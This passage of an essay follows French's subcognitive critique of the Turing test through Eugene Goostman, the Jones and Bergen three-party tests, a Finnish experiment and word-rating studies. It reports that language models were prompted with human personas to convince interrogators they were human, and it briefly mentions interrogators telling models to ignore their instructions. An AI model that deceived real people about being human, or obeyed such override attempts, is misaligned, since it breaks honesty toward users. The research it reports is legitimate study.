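French and Labiouse also have a reply in case a program like Turney's does work. Their interrogator is "a very smart woman" who keeps up with artificial intelligence. After polling people, she runs her questions through the program, discards those it answers as people do, and uses only the rest in the test. On this view, a program defeats French's argument only if she has no questions left.

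This claim could be refuted in principle, since French and Labiouse name the result that would refute it. In practice, it would be demanding but testable if the questioner had a fixed number of questions or days. Without a limit, it is unfalsifiable for practical purposes, because a defender of French could always respond to a machine's success by saying that she should have tried more questions.

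If the interrogator questioned a person in advance and kept only the questions that person answered unusually, the person would also look less human than almost anybody else, despite having lived a human life. A fair version of the test would have to check that the machine's remaining errors were larger than those she could find in the same way for an ordinary person. Turney's program would surely have failed this check too, since few people think a lawyer is more like a telephone than a shark.

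The interrogator also has to do more under the fallback than under French's original argument. In the 1990 version, she only had to poll people, and her questions would then expose any disembodied computer. Now she has to practise on the program, or at least on its method, before the test begins. She could not do that if the machine's makers had kept it secret. Even if her screened questions exposed a machine, that would not show that it failed because it had not lived a human life, since another program might answer them after learning from more text or learning better from it.

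## Reassessments since 2012

### French's two papers of 2012

French returned to the test twice in 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth, and came to different conclusions. In April he suggested that a machine might pass after all. He asked readers to imagine a record of everything they had ever said, heard, written, read and seen, along with similar records for perhaps millions of other people. Researchers had already recorded 85% of one infant's waking life from birth to age three. French asked whether it was so far-fetched that a machine with good enough software could use such records to build associations like a person's, and pass.

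By December he was pessimistic again. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) wrote that the goal of building a machine that passes would "probably never be achieved" and that researchers should drop it. He granted that the new data would let computers answer questions about people's feelings and reactions that they would have had no hope of answering ten years earlier. But he argued that some "unfair" questions would always remain, such as his earlier one about the ring fingers. Even if somebody posted that answer on the web, thousands of other human quirks could trip up a computer, including how long people take to multiply large numbers and which words they misspell.

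The two papers are partly compatible. The April paper is about what a machine could do with rich enough records, and the December paper is about what anyone is likely to build. Most of the December examples also concern bodies and reaction times, not associations. French could therefore hold that a machine might learn human associations from records and still be exposed by a question about its ring fingers. But that position abandons his 1990 argument, in which the associations alone were enough to expose a computer that had not lived a human life. He did not present it as a retreat, and called his December point "essentially the same one" he had made in 1990. He also used the finger question in April as an example of something a machine could look up, and in December to show why machines would fail.

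French instead wanted a computer that admits to being one and is still good company. He compared it to a priest who has never married but whose second-hand knowledge of marriage is good enough to be useful when he counsels engaged couples. The comparison fits poorly with French's older argument, because in making it he concedes that a great deal about an experience can be learned from people who have had it.

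French does not seem to have published anything on what language models mean for his argument. His laboratory's profile page, LEAD's *Fiche de French Robert M*, lists papers as late as 2023 but none on the subject. The list is weak evidence, because it omits both of his 2012 papers.

### From Eugene Goostman to GPT-4

In June 2014 the organizers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 10 of its 30 judges (33%). The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who interviewed it at the time, recalls in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that he asked whether it read The New Yorker. It replied that it read so many books that it couldn't remember which. Most of its replies were canned, childish and evasive, and its character excused them, much as paranoia had excused PARRY's.

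A sample of 30 is also too small to be conclusive. With ten interrogators fooled, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 51%, so the program might fool far fewer than 30% of interrogators in a larger trial. Even taken at face value, the result came fourteen years after Turing's date.

Stronger evidence came from large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players who were paired with a bot identified it correctly 60% of the time. The paper also reports results from the work of the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, which began with *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). With their best prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66%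 for real people.

In these games the interrogator talked to only one partner, so the error rates are not directly comparable with Turing's 30%. An unsure interrogator can call every partner human, or every partner a machine, and has nobody to compare the partner with. The three-party test removes both problems, and it made a large difference. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that in earlier three-party tests of older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. One team, which thought previous experimenters had strayed from Turing's instructions, followed those instructions closely in a test of GPT-4-Turbo, and only one participant misidentified the model.

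### The three-party tests of 2025

The first controlled three-party tests to meet Turing's threshold came in March 2025. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two experiments with games of up to five minutes. One used 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and the other used 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to a person and a machine on a split screen and could ask about anything. A typical game had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

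Two of the language models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two kinds of prompt. The plain prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and these models after trying five prompts and seven models. For comparison they included an older model, GPT-4o, and a version of ELIZA. Across 1,023 games the win rates were:

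| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators were right 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70% and below the 50% expected from guessing. Even with the plain prompt, both newer models met Turing's figure overall, although they narrowly missed it with the undergraduates. So machines have reached the level of play Turing forecast, but about 25 years late and with much more storage than he allowed. At one binary digit each, the 405 billion learned numbers in LLaMa-3.1-405B would fill about 400 times the 10^9 digits Turing thought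 would be enough.

ELIZA's score shows how modest the forecast was. On Prolific, this 1960s program fooled interrogators in 20 of 73 games, and two more would have taken it past 30%. But ELIZA might not have come this close in 2000. Jones and Bergen found that many people chose it as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, and one interrogator didn't think an AI would be so rude. People in 2000 had not used fluent chatbots, and might have taken the same rudeness as a sign of a bad program.

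Expectations also help to explain how a machine could seem more human than real people. If GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses had been indistinguishable, its win rate would have been about 50%. It was 73%, so anyone who reversed the interrogators' verdicts would have identified the human nearly three times out of four. Jones and Bergen consider whether this counts as failing a test of indistinguishability. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person could beat another in the same way. This defence is reasonable, but it means GPT-4.5 won by matching the interrogators' idea of a person, which is easier to learn than everything a real person might say.

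Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences in half. They asked about knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried standard tricks for breaking a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few people used these approaches, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily answer these because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

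In 2026 Jones and Bergen added a third experiment, with fifteen-minute games and 205 people from Prolific. Nobody could end a game early, and a typical conversation with each witness had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time therefore helped interrogators detect ELIZA but not the language models.

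### Objections to the result

Marcus responded to the 2025 experiments by saying that the bar was artificially low, and credited the researcher Toby Ord with quickly spotting weaknesses in the fine print. Marcus argued that a machine that fools many people for a few minutes would not necessarily fool a trained judge for hours. This is a good objection to the claim that a machine has passed an unrestricted test in French's sense, because fifteen minutes with an untrained interrogator is an easier test than hours with an expert. Jones and Bergen themselves propose longer tests, expert judges, payment for right answers and practice with feedback. The objection does not apply to the claim that machines have reached the level Turing forecast, since he specified an average interrogator and five minutes.

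Marcus also pointed out that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona to play. ELIZA did beat GPT-4o, but by only two percentage points, a gap too small to mean anything in samples of about 130 games each. GPT-4.5 without a persona scored thirteen points above ELIZA, although that difference was not statistically significant either. Marcus's claim that the models needed coaching is better supported. Bergen largely agrees, saying in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the persona into a model instead of putting it in a prompt.

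Marcus complains more broadly that the Turing test measures human gullibility, and many specialists agree. Speakers at a Royal Society meeting in London in October 2025, held for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, called for the test's retirement, according to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". French had also called for the test's retirement in 2012, but he thought it so hard that machines would probably never pass it, whereas the speakers in London thought it too easy to be worth passing.

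Gullibility cannot be the whole explanation, though. The interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of games, but they correctly identified the person in 77% of games against ELIZA.

### A longer test in Finnish

A Finnish experiment answers some of these objections. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to do worse in Finnish, because it would have learned from less Finnish text and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish. They predicted in advance that judges would do better than chance.

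Each of the 36 people who finished the experiment played two games at once, as the judge in one and the human respondent in the other. Judges sent their questions to both another participant and ChatGPT 5.2. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right (47%), 16 were wrong (44%) and three were undecided. Even if all three undecided judges had chosen correctly, the success rate would have been 56%, well below the 70% in Turing's forecast.

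Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That standard is lenient for 36 games, since the 95% interval for the share of correct verdicts runs from about 32% to 63%. The games were also less thorough than their length suggests, because judges asked only about five questions each. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer to match, which removed one possible clue.

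The experiment is more persuasive on coaching. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt. The resulting prompt described a Finn between 18 and 35 who doesn't know everything, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. Bergen's remark that models struggle to work out how to appear human may therefore already be out of date, although the researchers still had to ask for a persona.

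The model's colloquial Finnish misled the judges. In 23 exchanges a judge cited colloquial language as a sign of the human, and only two of those verdicts were right. Judges did better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models, and slightly better than chance when they relied on memories, feelings and tastes. They gained no advantage in the 14 exchanges where they looked for signs of a body or of sensory contact with the world, the approach closest to what French recommended. That sample is small, and an earlier result points the other way. Segersven and Henttonen report that in a Turing test among rock climbers, a language model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

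### Language models and subcognitive questions

Unlike French's interrogator, none of these interrogators had polled people beforehand. An amateur who asks what it's like to fall in love can only guess what a person would say. The fact that questions about experience failed in San Diego and Finland is therefore evidence against the simple idea that such questions expose a machine, but it is much weaker evidence against French's full procedure.

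Psychologists who study word meaning have come closer to that procedure without intending to. They ask large groups of people to rate how strongly they experience what a word names through each of the senses and through action. They can then give a language model nearly the same instructions and compare its ratings with the human averages. This is much like French's "Rate Xs as Ys", with the human averages serving as a profile. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, models have reproduced many kinds of human word ratings, but Xu and colleagues found that they may have difficulty with sensory and action ratings when the words appear in isolation, a pattern French would predict.

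The same paper cites a later result by Wu and colleagues that French would not have expected. They trained a model further on some of the human ratings, and its performance improved substantially. This arguably gives the machine part of the Profile, but if a model can learn from a sample of ratings how people would rate other words, its makers don't need to poll people about everything. French had thought that need was the insuperable obstacle.

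It is also uncertain how much of a person's network of associations comes from having a body. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, write that people acquire concepts partly through seeing, tasting and grasping things and partly from language alone, including from which words occur together. A machine could learn the second part in roughly the way people do. In *Language writ large*, Stevan Harnad holds that language models completely lack the sensory and motor contact with the world that connects people's words to things, but suggests that some of their apparent depth may come from constraints built into human language at large scale. If so, French underestimated in 1990 how much of what people learn by living in the world is also contained in text, whether or not a machine that learns it understands anything.

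The rating studies still do not adequately test French's claim. The distance between a model's ratings and the human average would identify it as a machine only if ordinary individuals' ratings were closer to that average. The studies also use real words and fairly plain questions, while French's best examples use invented names and odd comparisons, such as the one about Coca-Cola.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that puts questions like French's to a language model and checks the answers against a poll, let alone one in which an interrogator uses such questions to tell a model from a person. Turney's 2001 work with a search engine is apparently still the only systematic attempt at French's own questions. A new experiment would not be hard to arrange. It would need a poll of a few hundred people, about fifty questions that nobody has discussed in print, and a three-party test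 like the one Jones and Bergen built.
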